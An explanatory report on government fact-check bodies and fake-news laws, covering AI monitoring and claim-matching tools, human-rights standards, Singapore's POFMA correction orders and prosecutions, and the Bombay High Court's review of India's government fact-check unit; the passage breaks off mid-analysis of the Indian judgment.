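# Government truth authorities and AI verification tools: how they have been used against critics, and what safeguards they need

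## What government truth authorities do and what AI adds

A government truth authority is a public body or official with the power to declare other people's statements true or false. In some countries cabinet ministers hold this power and can rule on a single Facebook post. Elsewhere it belongs to a media regulator, a police unit or a president's communications office. A government fact-check unit is a state office that publishes verdicts on claims, usually about the government itself. Many of these bodies act alongside a fake-news law, which punishes or restricts statements because an authority judges them false or misleading.

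Laws against false news are older than social media. Eritrea's 1996 press law forbade journalists to spread unverified information and threatened fines for false news, according to Chesterman's *Lawful but Awful* (2025), a worldwide survey of such laws by a law professor at the National University of Singapore. Most of the laws came later. The American election and the Brexit vote of 2016 made online falsehood a lasting concern for governments, the Covid-19 pandemic increased that concern, and since late 2022 generative AI (software that produces text, images, sound and video on request) has given them another reason to legislate. AI also gives the authorities new tools, which can scan huge numbers of posts for claims about a ministry, suggest a verdict on each and remove copies of whatever the ministry bans.

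### Five steps

In an invented example, a woman posts that the tap water in her district has made forty people ill. An authority can respond in up to five steps. It finds the post. It checks the claim, perhaps by calling the water company. It labels the claim by publishing a verdict such as "false". It compels someone to act through a correction order or a takedown order. A correction order legally requires the recipient to publish a notice saying that the statement is false, with the original left in place, while a takedown order legally requires the recipient to remove the content or block access to it. Finally, the authority punishes the woman with a fine or a prosecution.

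The harm done by a wrong verdict depends on the body's powers, even when the checking is equally bad. Some bodies only label posts. If such a body wrongly calls the post false, it adds one more statement to a public argument. The woman can post her hospital papers, a newspaper can print them beside the denial, and the mistake embarrasses the ministry. If the same body can issue binding orders, its mistake changes what everyone else can read. The woman may have to obey first and argue afterwards, and the outbreak may be over by the time a court hears her. If the body can also punish, the mistake may cost her a job or her liberty. It also discourages people who never posted anything from speaking, such as the nurse who treated the forty patients.

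In practice, labelling can become compulsion, because a ministry with no legal power over a platform can still pressure it. The 2017 *Joint Declaration on Freedom of Expression and "Fake News", Disinformation and Propaganda* deplored efforts to "privatise" control by pressing internet companies to restrict content. It was issued by the free-expression monitors of the United Nations, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. A fact-check unit that punishes nobody may also publish a verdict that a prosecutor then copies into a charge sheet, so the powers of the whole state matter, not just those of the unit.

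### The tools for each step

AI monitoring software scans public posts to find claims, topics or accounts of interest to an authority. A typical system turns speech into text, splits the text into sentences and scores each one for how likely it is to contain a checkable claim. "Forty people are ill" scores high and "the mayor is a fool" scores low. Staff then review the highest-scoring sentences. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, runs tools that scan around 350,000 sentences a day on the major social platforms and pass possible falsehoods to human reviewers, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*, a running digest of news and research. The method works the same way whoever runs it, so a ministry could give similar software a list of opposition accounts.

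Checking claims is slow, and claim-matching software saves staff from checking the same claim again. The software converts each sentence into a long list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares a new post with the claims that checkers have already ruled on. If the similarity passes a threshold, the software attaches the old verdict to the new post or suggests it to a member of staff. Somebody has to choose that threshold, and if it is high, the software misses paraphrases. If it is low, the software may match "the water made forty people ill", "did the water make forty people ill?" and "the ministry denies that the water made forty people ill", which share most of their words but mean different things.

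Chatbots go further and propose verdicts on claims that nobody has checked yet. They are one kind of AI verification tool, software that gives or suggests a verdict on whether a claim, image or recording is true or authentic. Many check claims against a set of sources, called a reference set. The software searches the set for relevant passages, and a language model uses them to write an answer. In June 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets, launched a chatbot that draws only on the roughly 12,000 outlets its analysts consider reliable.

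Whoever picks the reference set decides much of the answer. If the set contains only ministry statements, a chatbot that follows its sources faithfully will not report a water-borne outbreak until the ministry announces one. General-purpose chatbots also differ in their choice of sources. The Berlin research centre Agora Digitale Transformation put 675 news queries to five AI systems in Germany. According to EU DisinfoLab's summary of the study, ChatGPT and Perplexity used mainly journalism, while Claude, Gemini and Google's search summaries relied more heavily on government and civil-society sources.

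Detectors of synthetic media address a separate question, whether a machine made or altered a picture, recording or text. Developers train them on large collections of genuine and generated files to recognise statistical differences between the two, and the result is usually a probability. Alternatively, a generator can embed a hidden mark in its output, or a news organisation can mark its own pictures at the source. Chesterman considers synthetic text nearly impossible to label consistently and expects the same to become true of images and video, in which case marking human-made content may be easier.

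Automated matching serves the compelling step by finding copies or near-copies of content already ruled against and treating them the same way. The software reduces a banned video to a short fingerprint that changes little when someone crops or compresses the file, then compares new uploads with the stored fingerprints. Large platforms already automate most of their removals. TikTok says that automated technology accounted for 97 per cent of its removals between January and April 2026. A takedown order against one video can therefore lead to thousands of removals, including the removal of a clip in which a journalist shows the video to dispute the ban.

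Authorities don't need a separate tool to punish people, because monitoring and matching already record who posted what and who shared it. Each of these tools also wrongly flags some true or lawful statements as false (false positives).

AI reduces the work in some of the five steps more than in others. Finding posts and removing copies now take very little effort, but checking a claim that water is unsafe still requires someone to collect a sample. A government that buys the software without hiring more checkers will issue more verdicts on the same amount of evidence. Its critics also lose some protection, because officials used to have time to pursue only a few of them.

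Gregory Asmolov, a researcher at King's College London, worries more about how verdicts are reached. When volunteers check claims together, their disagreements are visible. Asmolov argues in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (2026) that AI-driven checking concentrates the power to define what is credible in opaque systems whose output people often treat as neutral. The article is a commentary, and Asmolov calls the evidence on how states use such systems partial. But the argument does not depend on states using them heavily, because a reader who sees only a verdict cannot tell which sources a ministry left out.

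### Labels about origin and labels about truth

A synthetic-content label marks content as made or altered by AI, which does not establish whether its message is true. An authority that treats the label as evidence that the message is false can discredit a true report, even if everything the authority says about the picture is accurate.

Asmolov recounts that fact-checkers associated with the Iranian regime presented AI-modified protest images as evidence that Western propagandists had staged the protests. The protests were real, so the fact-checkers' conclusion was false, even though an "altered with AI" label would have been correct on every image.

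In the opposite case, someone uses a genuine image to support a false claim, which requires no AI. In September 2017, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations showed the General Assembly a photograph of a young woman with a badly wounded face as evidence of Indian violence in Kashmir. The photojournalist Heidi Levine had taken it in Gaza in 2014. Because the photograph was genuine, even a perfect detector of faked images would not have flagged it.

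Evidence is mixed on how readers interpret labels showing that content was made by AI. A 2026 report by the research body IPIE, drawing on 24 randomised trials with more than 33,000 participants, found that the labels' effects depend on their design. A ministry therefore cannot assume that the public will read "made by AI" as describing only how a picture was made, and not as a judgement on the story behind it. Politicians have a motive to encourage this confusion. Chesterman describes the "liar's dividend", a term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron. Once fakes are common, people dismiss genuine scandals as fake, which benefits the person caught out.

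### The case for official verdicts

Some false statements quickly do serious harm. In 2018 mobs in India killed several people after rumours spread on WhatsApp. In January 2024 automated calls in a cloned version of Joe Biden's voice advised voters in New Hampshire to stay home from the primary. A company worker in Hong Kong paid out £20 million after a video call with deepfakes, AI-made likenesses of real people. During the pandemic people read that they should swallow bleach, and exaggerated stories about vaccines raised the death toll in some places. Foreign intelligence services run similar campaigns that are larger and easier to deny than older propaganda. Chesterman reviews all of these harms. During a disaster, a false report that a bridge is open can also kill people within the hour.

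Governments also often hold the records that settle a factual dispute. The water authority has the test results, the election office has the list of polling stations, and the medicines regulator knows which drugs it has licensed. A state that stayed silent while a rumour about any of these spread would be failing at its job. The 2017 rapporteurs themselves wrote that state actors should take care to disseminate reliable information about matters such as public health, security and the environment.

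The fact that the government holds the records is a strong argument for letting it publish them, but a much weaker one for letting it compel or punish people. If the ministry has clean test results, it can put them online, where anyone can compare them with the woman's post. When a claim concerns the government's own conduct, the office that holds the records is also the accused, and it can release the helpful records and withhold the rest. Chesterman notes that it is often unclear whether a measure is meant to protect public institutions or the political fortunes of whoever is in office.

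Defenders of stronger powers can reply that published fact-checks do only modest good on average and often fail to reach the people most susceptible to misinformation, as Asmolov notes in a review of the research. A correction order addresses the problem of reach, because the notice appears where readers of the original will see it. But the same research shows that people tend to reject corrections that threaten their political identity, and a correction order does nothing about that. People may be even quicker to reject a correction that bears a minister's name.

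### How common the laws and the jailings are

By Chesterman's count, 102 of the 193 United Nations member states had at least one law aimed at false or harmful online information by the end of 2023, up from 37 in 2016. The number of laws rose from 45 to 151. Countries with weaker civil liberties tended to legislate first, but the steepest recent growth came in the United Nations' group of Western states, where the number with such a law rose from two to 14. The most common stated purpose was national security, broadly understood. The number of public health laws tripled from 11 in 2019 to 33 in 2020, and governments later repealed at least eight of them.

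The count is broad enough to include the 1996 American statute that mainly shields platforms from liability for what users post, which is close to the opposite of a fake-news law. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025) covered a shorter period, 2010 to 2022, and found that 80 countries passed new misinformation laws or amended old ones. Neither figure measures how often governments enforce the laws.

Fines and prison terms are the most common powers in Chesterman's data, and powers to remove content are more common than powers to correct it. Chesterman also scored each country's laws out of 20, with more points for harsher penalties and for covering people who share a falsehood innocently. China, Kyrgyzstan, Singapore, Syria, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates received the maximum score. Fewer than a quarter of the laws and proposals in CNTI's 2024 review, *Most “Fake News” Legislation Risks Doing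 More Harm Than Good*, explicitly define "fake news", and in many cases a body under government control decides what counts as false.

Imprisonment is harder to count. The Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a New York nonprofit, counted 330 journalists in prison on 1 December 2025 in its annual census. CPJ's *2025 journalist jailings remain stubbornly high; harsh prison conditions pervasive* gives no worldwide total for those held on false-news charges, but it identifies three, all in Venezuela: the editor Rory Branker, and the reporter Nakary Mena Ramos and camera operator Giani González, whom the authorities jailed after a report on rising crime. At least two of the three have reportedly been released since, according to CPJ's *Journalist jailings imperil a free press worldwide* (2026). Earlier censuses gave worldwide totals for false-news charges of nine in 2016, 21 in 2017 and 28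 in 2018, according to Proto Thema's *Imprisoned reporters globally approaches record high report says* (2018).

The 2025 figure of three is certainly too low. Most imprisoned journalists, 61 per cent, faced "anti-state" charges such as terrorism, and that category overlaps with false news. CPJ's *In record year, China, Israel, and Myanmar are world’s leading jailers*, on the 2024 census, lists false news among the anti-state laws that Myanmar's military tribunals use. It also records two journalists in Jordan serving a year each under a law against posts deemed fake. *National Security as a Weapon Against Journalism* (2026), from the press-freedom group Reporters Without Borders (RSF), treats "fake news" charges as a newer kind of national-security charge. CPJ's census also leaves out anyone jailed and released between one December count and the next, and everyone who is not a journalist.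 It does suggest that governments intent on jailing a reporter usually bring more serious charges than false news.

### The human-rights test

International law allows some restrictions on false statements. The main text on the subject is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966. Article 19, as reproduced by the Australian Human Rights Commission, protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart "information and ideas of all kinds", and does not require the information to be correct. A state may limit that freedom only if the limit passes three tests.

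The first is legality, which means that a law must provide for the restriction. The rapporteurs said in 2017 that general bans based on vague ideas such as "false news" do not meet this requirement and that states should abolish them. Many of the laws that never define the term may therefore not meet it either.

A restriction must also serve a legitimate aim. *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, Article 19.3*, as reprinted by the Abdorrahman Boroumand Center, limits these aims to protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Accuracy for its own sake is not on the list. A government that wants to suppress the post about the tap water therefore has to name a harm to one of these interests, though "public order" is broad enough that most governments can find one.

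Necessity is the hardest test to meet. The rapporteurs add that the measure must be proportionate to the interest it protects. If publishing the water results would calm the district, a takedown order is hard to justify, and a prison sentence is even harder to justify. Opinions have stronger protection. The UN Human Rights Committee (2011), which interprets the covenant, holds that suspending freedom of opinion is never necessary, even in a state of emergency.

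The covenant binds only states that have ratified it, and in 2017 China, Malaysia and Singapore had not. The declaration is not binding, but it is more specific, and two of its clauses apply directly to AI. Under the first, platforms should be liable for failing to remove a user's post only if they defy an order from an independent and impartial body such as a court. A minister's order does not meet that standard. Under the second, filtering systems that a government imposes and users cannot control are "not justifiable as a restriction on freedom of expression". Automated matching under a standing government order looks very much like such a system. The rapporteurs also wrote that state actors should not make or spread statements that they know, or reasonably should know, to be false.

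## Singapore: ministers who order corrections

Singapore's ministers usually respond to online statements they consider false by ordering a correction rather than a removal. The Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act (POFMA) has given them this power since 2 October 2019. How much milder a correction order is than a takedown depends largely on what happens to recipients who refuse or disagree.

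### From a post to an order

Under the text reproduced in LawPlayer's *Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act 2019* (2019), any minister can start the process if someone has communicated a false statement of fact in Singapore and the minister believes an order is in the public interest. The Act defines both falsehood and the public interest broadly. A statement counts as false if it is misleading, wholly or in part, on its own or in context. The public interest includes security, public health, elections and relations between groups. It also includes preventing "a diminution of public confidence" in how the government does its work, so a minister may act against a false statement solely because it makes people trust the government less.

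The minister instructs the POFMA Office, which issues the order. The Act requires the Office to carry out ministers' instructions, so no independent body checks the minister's finding first. An order can be issued to someone who lives abroad or did not know the statement was false, and the recipient pays the cost of complying.

The Singapore Democratic Party (SDP), an opposition party, received three correction orders ten weeks after the law took effect. It had published an article and two Facebook posts arguing that foreign workers were displacing local professionals. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *The Online Citizen Pte Ltd v Attorney-General* (2021) sets out the dates. The Minister for Manpower had the orders issued on 14 December 2019, with a deadline of 4 pm the next day. The party complied by putting a notice at the top of each item stating that it contained a false statement of fact.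 On 3 January it asked the same minister to cancel the orders. The minister refused three days later, and only then could the party go to court.

Under the Act, the recipient of an order must ask the minister to change or cancel it before appealing to the High Court. The order stays in force during both steps unless the court suspends it during the appeal, which it can do only if the recipient shows a plausible case that compliance is technically impossible. A pending appeal is not a defence for failing to comply. An individual who disobeys without a reasonable excuse faces a fine of up to S$20,000, up to a year in prison, or both, and an organisation faces a fine of up to S$500,000.

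An appeal is heard quickly, and the court fees are fairly low. According to a guide from the Singapore Courts, a recipient has 14 days to file after the minister's refusal, filing costs S$200 plus a charge for documents, and the first three days of hearing are free. The court sets the hearing for the sixth working day after the papers are in order. A company must also pay a lawyer. The SDP filed on 8 January 2020 and had its hearing on 16 and 17 January. It lost on 5 February and appealed again, and the Court of Appeal ruled on 8 October 2021, almost 22 months after the orders.

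### Orders that correct and orders that block

A correction order to an author is one of several kinds of order. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) counts 92 cases, some of which, like the SDP's, produced several orders.

| Order | Who receives it | What it requires | Issued to 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction direction | The person who communicated the statement | Publish a notice; the original may stay | 146 |
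| Targeted correction direction | The platform that carried the statement | Show the notice to users in Singapore who see the post | 39 |
| General correction direction | Selected platforms, newspapers, broadcasters or telecoms companies | Carry the notice to users or readers generally | 5 |
| Stop communication direction | The person who communicated the statement | Make the statement unavailable in Singapore | 0 |
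| Disabling direction | The platform that carried the statement | Cut off access to the statement in Singapore | 0 |
| Account restriction direction | Selected platforms | Shut out fake accounts or bots | 0 |
| Access blocking order | Internet service providers | Block a site after someone disobeys a direction | 5 |
| Access disabling order | A platform | Block a declared online location that breaks its conditions | 3 |

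A minister can make a website or account a "declared online location" if at least three different falsehoods covered by POFMA orders were first published there in the previous six months. The owner must then warn visitors about the declaration and may not earn money from running the site or account. No court has to confirm the falsehoods first, so a minister's earlier orders are enough to justify this harsher measure. By July 2026 ministers had made ten such declarations covering 27 locations, and the declarations had expired for 16 of them.

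Ministers have never used their powers to order an author or a platform to remove a particular statement. On paper, POFMA is among the harshest laws in Chesterman's survey, so the zeros in the table count in the government's favour. But the eight blocks also restrict what people can read, because blocking a website cuts off all its articles, including those no minister has faulted.

### What the courts will and will not review

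The Court of Appeal heard the SDP's case together with one from The Online Citizen, an independent news site. In January 2020 the site had reported a Malaysian rights group's allegation that officers at Changi Prison were instructed to kick a prisoner's neck until it snapped if the rope broke during an execution. On 22 January the Minister for Home Affairs ordered a correction by eight the next morning.

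The Attorney-General argued that the constitution does not protect false speech and that a false statement is false even before a court rules on it. The court disagreed and held that the constitution protects a statement until a court finds it false. According to the news site Mothership (2021), Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon thought it "untenable" to treat a statement as false because a minister had said it was.

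The protection had little effect in this case. According to the Singapore Courts case brief *Deconstructing the legal contours of POFMA*, the judges held that a correction order does not restrict free speech at all, because the author may keep the text online, edit it and tell readers that a challenge is under way. They also rejected The Online Citizen's argument that the notice forces authors to defame themselves. This reasoning suits a correction order much better than a stop communication direction, which would remove the statement and which ministers have not yet issued for a court to consider. The judges added that the law would be constitutional even if it did restrict speech, because falsehoods that undermine trust in government can threaten public order.

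They then laid down five steps for deciding whether an order stands:

1. The court works out what the minister meant by the statement named in the order.
2. It asks whether the article or post actually contains that statement, as its audience would read it.
3. It asks whether a reasonable person would take the statement as fact.
4. It asks whether the statement is false or misleading.
5. It asks whether the statement reached at least one user in Singapore.

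Much of the SDP case concerned the second step. The party's article referred to "a rising proportion" of Singaporean professionals, managers, executives and technicians losing their jobs. The minister read this as a claim that the number of local layoffs had been rising, and objected to it. The High Court judge, Ang Cheng Hock, rejected that reading because the party had written "proportion", but upheld the orders on a different reading. The Court of Appeal returned to the minister's reading, holding that it was enough that an appreciable segment of the article's audience would have understood the phrase to mean a rising number.

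Under this rule, if a text has several reasonable meanings, one false meaning is enough to support an order. An author can therefore write a defensible sentence and still have to post a notice about what some readers may take it to mean. The judges reasoned that the law exists to act quickly against falsehoods, and that searching for the single correct meaning would defeat that purpose. This is a fair argument for a fast rebuttal, but a weaker one for making the author publish it under threat of prison.

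The SDP's only success also came at the second step. The minister had read a chart about "local" employment as covering both citizens and permanent residents. The court found that the party's audience would have taken "local" to mean citizens only, since the post referred to home-grown talent, and set aside the half of the third order that concerned the chart. Mothership reported that the Ministry of Manpower responded by stressing that the court had upheld all three orders on the claim about layoffs.

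### Who has to prove what

Two High Court judges had disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Ang put it on the minister, reasoning that freedom of speech is the starting point in the constitution and that an author has far less information and money than a ministry. The judge in The Online Citizen's case put the burden on the author.

The Court of Appeal put the initial burden on the recipient, who must show a prima facie case of reasonable suspicion that the order fails on one of the grounds in the Act. The minister must then produce evidence that the ground does not apply, and the court decides on the balance of probabilities. The judges reasoned mainly that courts presume officials act lawfully until someone gives a reason to doubt it, and that without a threshold, people could bring baseless challenges and force the minister to prove the case each time.

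The threshold appears low, but The Online Citizen could not meet it. Its report relied on the rights group's account, which relied on an unnamed former prison officer. The site offered no evidence that the account was true, and the judges called the allegations baseless. It had attributed the claims to the group and asked the ministry for comment, but this made no difference. The allegations may have been baseless, but a reporter with a true story and a frightened source would have been in the same position. The prison service holds the records of executions, and the minister who ordered the correction was responsible for prisons.

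The Act also allows appeals on only three grounds: the recipient did not communicate the statement, the statement is true or is not one of fact, or compliance is technically impossible. The minister alone decides whether the order serves the public interest. A judge hearing an appeal therefore does not consider whether a press release would have worked just as well, the central question in the necessity test under international human-rights law.

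Few challenges have succeeded. The one success in these cases came in 2021, when the SDP got half of an order set aside. A later SDP challenge failed in the High Court, according to the legal news site Legal Wires, and the government reports that The Online Citizen has lost all three of its challenges. No court in these cases has found that a minister called a true statement false.

### Who receives the orders

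The official totals do not separate politicians, activists, news sites and ordinary users, and the rights groups that criticise the law give no count either. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and CIVICUS, asserts that ministers have used POFMA "overwhelmingly" against human-rights defenders and government critics. Government documents show that at least 37 of the 146 correction orders, or a quarter, went to three recipients. The Online Citizen received 25, the opposition politician Kenneth Jeyaretnam at least nine and the SDP at least three.

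The figure doesn't settle whether ministers single out critics. The government's explanation is that the site drew many orders because it published many falsehoods. Testing this would require checking whether equally false statements that flatter the government also drew orders. Either way, the law's design makes a skewed result likely, because ministers initiate the orders and damage to confidence in the government is one of the listed reasons for acting. A citizen who believes a minister has said something false would have to persuade another minister to order a correction.

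Ministers often rule on claims about their own departments. The POFMA Office's *Media Centre* lists orders issued between September 2025 and March 2026 by ministers responsible for law, home affairs, digital development, social and family matters, and culture. In the cases that went to court, the Minister for Manpower had ruled on claims about layoffs and the Minister for Home Affairs on claims about hangings.

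#### The Online Citizen

The measures can build up against a single outlet, as they have with The Online Citizen. Ministers designated its website, Facebook page and X account as declared online locations in July 2023 and again in July 2025. On 23 March 2026, the Minister for Law ordered a correction to its article about the reappointment of the Attorney-General. This time the notice had to appear in *The Straits Times*, the country's main English-language newspaper, as well as online.

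The order was the first to use the power to require a printed notice, according to *Singapore* (2026) by CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks restrictions on activism and the press. The publisher had to pay S$10,400 for the quarter-page notice. Three days later, a second order required another printed notice over an article about Singaporeans said to be serving in the Israeli army.

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) defended the printed notice by saying that falsehoods spread offline to people who never saw the original. It added that nobody had disputed 20 of the earlier orders against the site. When a member of parliament, Fadli Fawzi, asked why notices on the offending pages were not enough, MDDI replied that the site had kept publishing falsehoods despite 25 orders and two declarations.

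Falsehoods spread by word of mouth, so it is sensible for the government to inform newspaper readers. This does not explain why a small publisher should pay for the advertisement, especially one that a declaration had barred from earning money from its site. The fact that the orders were undisputed also does not prove that the statements were false. The site's editor, Terry Xu, declined to contest a separate defamation suit by two ministers because he considered Singapore's legal framework unfavourable to independent journalism, but he insisted that his reporting was accurate. The court in that case has ordered him to pay more than S$574,000 in damages and costs.

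#### Kenneth Jeyaretnam

Jeyaretnam, who lives abroad, received his ninth order in March 2025. He had written on Facebook that the government used its control of land and its immigration policy to raise land prices, including those of public housing, and so increase the value of the state's reserves. The Ministry of Finance's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025) replied that neither policy had this aim and that the Chief Valuer sets land values independently.

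Records could confirm the second part of the reply, but the first concerns the government's motives, which outsiders can only infer from its actions. Economists and voters everywhere argue about such inferences. If a rule treats claims about intention as statements of fact, the government can settle the argument by denying the intention. The ministry also complained that Jeyaretnam had not returned to Singapore to account for his actions, which seems irrelevant to a claim about land prices.

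#### East Asia Forum

Ministers have also ordered corrections from publishers abroad. In January 2025, East Asia Forum, an academic website based in Australia, published "Singapore's new prime minister entangled in old politics". Wong's *Singapore Again Blocks Australian Academic Website East Asia Forum* identifies the author as Michael Barr, an associate professor at Flinders University. The correction order of 22 January, in the POFMA Office's *Issuance of Correction Direction* (2025), stated that readers would be able to "read both versions and draw their own conclusions".

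East Asia Forum did not comply. After three reminders, according to MDDI, the minister ordered internet providers to block the whole website in Singapore and promised to lift the block if the site complied in full. Meta, LinkedIn and X received targeted orders to show the correction to users in Singapore who had seen or would see the site's posts.

In a similar case in 2023, access to East Asia Forum was blocked in Singapore. The Online Citizen (2023) reported that the order concerned statements about the independence of the anti-corruption bureau and the then prime minister's handling of extramarital affairs among members of parliament. After the block, East Asia Forum asked for the order to be cancelled, explaining that it had removed the article. The minister cancelled the order, and the block ended on 22 September, as the POFMA Office's *MCI Directs IMDA to Remove Access Blocking Orders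 to East Asia Forum* (2023) records. No one had ordered the article's removal, but a foreign publisher with many other articles to protect may find deletion easier than printing a statement it does not believe.

### The first prosecutions

Ministers used POFMA for more than six years before anyone was criminally charged under it. On 11 March 2026 the police and the POFMA Office charged Jay Ish'haq Rajoo, a vocal critic of the government, over four videos from 2023 to 2025. Three of the six charges allege that he communicated false statements of fact. The others are two counts of defamation and one of promoting ill will between racial groups.

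Spreading a false statement is a separate offence from disobeying an order. Prosecutors must show that the person knew or had reason to believe the statement was false. They must also show that it was likely to cause one of the listed harms, which again include reduced confidence in the government. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a S$50,000 fine, or ten years and S$100,000 if the person used a bot or fake account to spread the statement faster.

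Rajoo had already received correction orders over his TikTok videos and, in 2024, a conditional warning that required him to avoid criminal conduct for two years. He posted the notice required by another order in 2025. In its standard note on correction orders, the government says they carry no criminal sanction if the recipient complies. That is true of the order, but section 18 of the Act lets prosecutors bring charges over the statement itself, even if no correction order was issued.

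In October 2024 the activist Kokila Annamalai posted about Mohammad Azwan Bohari, a prisoner facing execution for a drug offence. The authorities objected to her claims that the state schedules executions arbitrarily and does not carry the burden of proving a trafficking charge, and ordered her to post a correction. She refused and explained why in an article titled "I Defy". Prosecutors charged her in April 2026 with disobeying the order. She contested the charge that October in the first trial of its kind, according to CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026). She faces up to a year in prison.

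Some of what she wrote may well be wrong. There is a legal answer to who carries the burden of proof in a drug case, and the government can publish it. But she is being prosecuted for refusing to post the government's notice. Whether her claims were true is a matter for a separate appeal, which she would have had to begin by applying to the minister.

### The government's defence

The government's best argument is that the original text stays up. Readers can compare Jeyaretnam's full post with the ministry's linked reply and decide that the ministry is unconvincing, which they couldn't do if the post were taken down.

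But besides adding a second version, the notice declares the author wrong on the author's own page, before any court has considered the question. The author may add that a challenge is pending, but few readers will follow the dispute to its end. The court eventually set aside the order behind the SDP's notice about its employment chart, long after most people would have stopped reading the post.

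The government also points to the pandemic. The POFMA Office notes that 21 of the 38 cases between 2020 and the first quarter of 2023 concerned COVID-19. This is a good argument for those years, because false health advice can kill and a correction places only a small burden on its author. But those 21 cases are only 23 per cent of the 92 to date, and 54 cases fall outside that period, either in the law's first three months or since April 2023. The recent orders described here concern land prices, executions and the appointment of the Attorney-General, which are ordinary subjects of political argument.

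Human Rights Watch and its partners want the charges dropped and object that POFMA has no public-interest defence. Such a defence would matter most in cases like the Changi report, where a news site relays a serious allegation it cannot yet prove. At present, the site's good faith affects whether it has committed a crime, but not whether it must publish the correction.

### Where software could come in

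In its statements on The Online Citizen, Jeyaretnam and East Asia Forum, the government attributes the decisions to ministers and mentions no AI tool for finding or checking posts. It does not explain how officials found the posts, so it is unclear whether they used AI monitoring.

Enforcing the Act could involve automated matching. A targeted correction order can require a large platform to attach the notice to identical copies of the material, and a disabling direction can require it to block them. Platforms as large as Facebook or TikTok would need software to find the copies. Ministers have issued no disabling directions, so any such matching under POFMA has so far been used only to attach notices.

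The limit to identical copies is a useful restraint because it excludes the paraphrases, questions and quotations that claim-matching software tends to confuse with the original claim. But a cautious platform may set its software to match more loosely than the order requires, and the notice will then appear on posts that no minister has read. Section 29 lets someone who posted the material appeal, but only on the grounds that the statement is true or is not a statement of fact. Neither ground helps a user whose post the software matched by mistake.

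## India: a government fact-check unit before the courts

India's central government runs a fact-check unit that publishes verdicts but cannot order anyone to remove a post. In 2023 the government tried to give these verdicts legal force by amending its rules for online platforms. The Bombay High Court struck down the amendment in 2024, after three judges disagreed over whether a state may enforce its own judgments on claims about itself.

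### What the unit does

The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, has run the Fact Check Unit since November 2019. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the unit takes up only claims about the central government, its ministries and its companies, and does not check opinions. People send in claims by WhatsApp, email or a web form, and the unit also looks for claims itself. Staff compare each claim with government websites, circulars and press releases, then ask the ministry concerned, and post the result on social media. A minister told parliament in August 2026 that state television and radio regularly repeat the verdicts, according to News On AIR's *Fact Check Unit in PIB mitigates fake news related to govt* (2026).

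The unit received 275,638 queries between April 2020 and 31 July 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Yearly Fact Checks*. It set aside 71 per cent because they did not concern the central government, which left 79,259. It has published 3,154 fact checks since December 2019, or roughly one for every 25 relevant queries, partly because one fact check can answer many people. The totals do not show how often the verdict was "true" or how many verdicts the unit later corrected.

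Much of this work is useful. If a forged circular claims to cancel an exam or announces a benefit that doesn't exist, the ministry can disprove it from its own records, and anyone can ask for an answer free of charge. Patel (2024), a judge of the Bombay High Court, noted in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India* that the government's sample of corrections covered the police, defence, medicine, elections and statements attributed to a former Chief Justice. The unit's listed tools are modest. Staff use reverse image search and video analysis to catch old footage presented as new, and the bureau mentions no software that suggests verdicts.

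The unit's weak point is that it relies only on official sources, not news reports or private research. Ministries may also refer claims to it, so a ministry that dislikes a report can request the check and then supply the information used to judge it. If a journalist shows that official figures are wrong, the unit can check the story only against those figures, so it can easily label an accurate report false. The bureau's sixteen questions and answers do not explain how an author can contest a verdict.

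### From a label to a legal threat

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act gives platforms "safe harbour", or protection from liability for what their users post, only if they follow the government's rules on due diligence. On 6 April 2023 the government amended one of those rules, rule 3(1)(b)(v) of the IT Rules, to require platforms to make "reasonable efforts" not to host information about the central government's business that a designated government unit had identified as "fake or false or misleading". Under rule 7, a platform that failed to comply would lose safe harbour and could face prosecution.

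The clause put pressure on the platform, although the dispute was between the government and the author. Once the unit marked a post, a platform that left it up would face legal risk for someone else's words.

Kunal Kamra, a stand-up comedian who satirises politics, challenged the clause, as did the Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines. The clause could not take effect until the government designated a unit. The government promised the court that it would wait, and extended the promise eleven times, according to the Supreme Court of India (2024). On 31 January 2024 the two High Court judges split. In March the High Court refused, by two to one, to make the government keep waiting while a third judge considered the case (Newslaundry, 2024). The government then announced that its unit was operational, and the Supreme Court suspended the announcement until the High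 Court had ruled, according to NDTV. The judges therefore had no record of the clause in use and had to base their arguments on its wording.

### Two readings of one sentence

Much of the judges' disagreement was about the rule's grammar. The older part covered content that "knowingly and intentionally communicates" patently false information, and the new clause followed an "or". Patel read the new clause as standing alone, so it would cover a post whose author believed it. The other judge, Gokhale (2024), in *Kunal Kamra v Union of India*, held that "knowingly and intentionally" applied to the new clause as well, which would limit it to deliberate falsehoods.

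The sentence allows either reading, but Patel had better evidence of how the government understood it. The government's written submissions quoted the existing unit's definition of "fake", which covers incorrect content spread "intentionally or unintentionally". Patel also argued that the older wording already covered deliberate falsehoods on every subject, so a clause that required intent would add nothing. Gokhale answered that the clause added a single office through which all ministries could complain to platforms. The Solicitor General, Tushar Mehta, had told the court that the platforms wanted one.

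Her reading would have made the law much milder. However, she accepted that a platform "has no way of determining the knowledge and intent of the user", so a company that receives a "fake" verdict cannot tell whether the author lied. The safeguard would take effect only in court, long after the company had decided whether to delete the post.

The judges also disagreed about whether the platform had to delete anything. Gokhale agreed with Mehta that a disclaimer would be enough, because platforms already attach warnings to doubtful content and the clause gave the unit no power to order a removal. Patel said that the rule required platforms "not to host" the material, and he read "reasonable efforts" only as an acknowledgement that nobody can remove every forwarded copy. He accepted the argument of Kamra's lawyers that platforms had no real choice, since a single post is worth almost nothing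 to a company and safe harbour protects its whole business.

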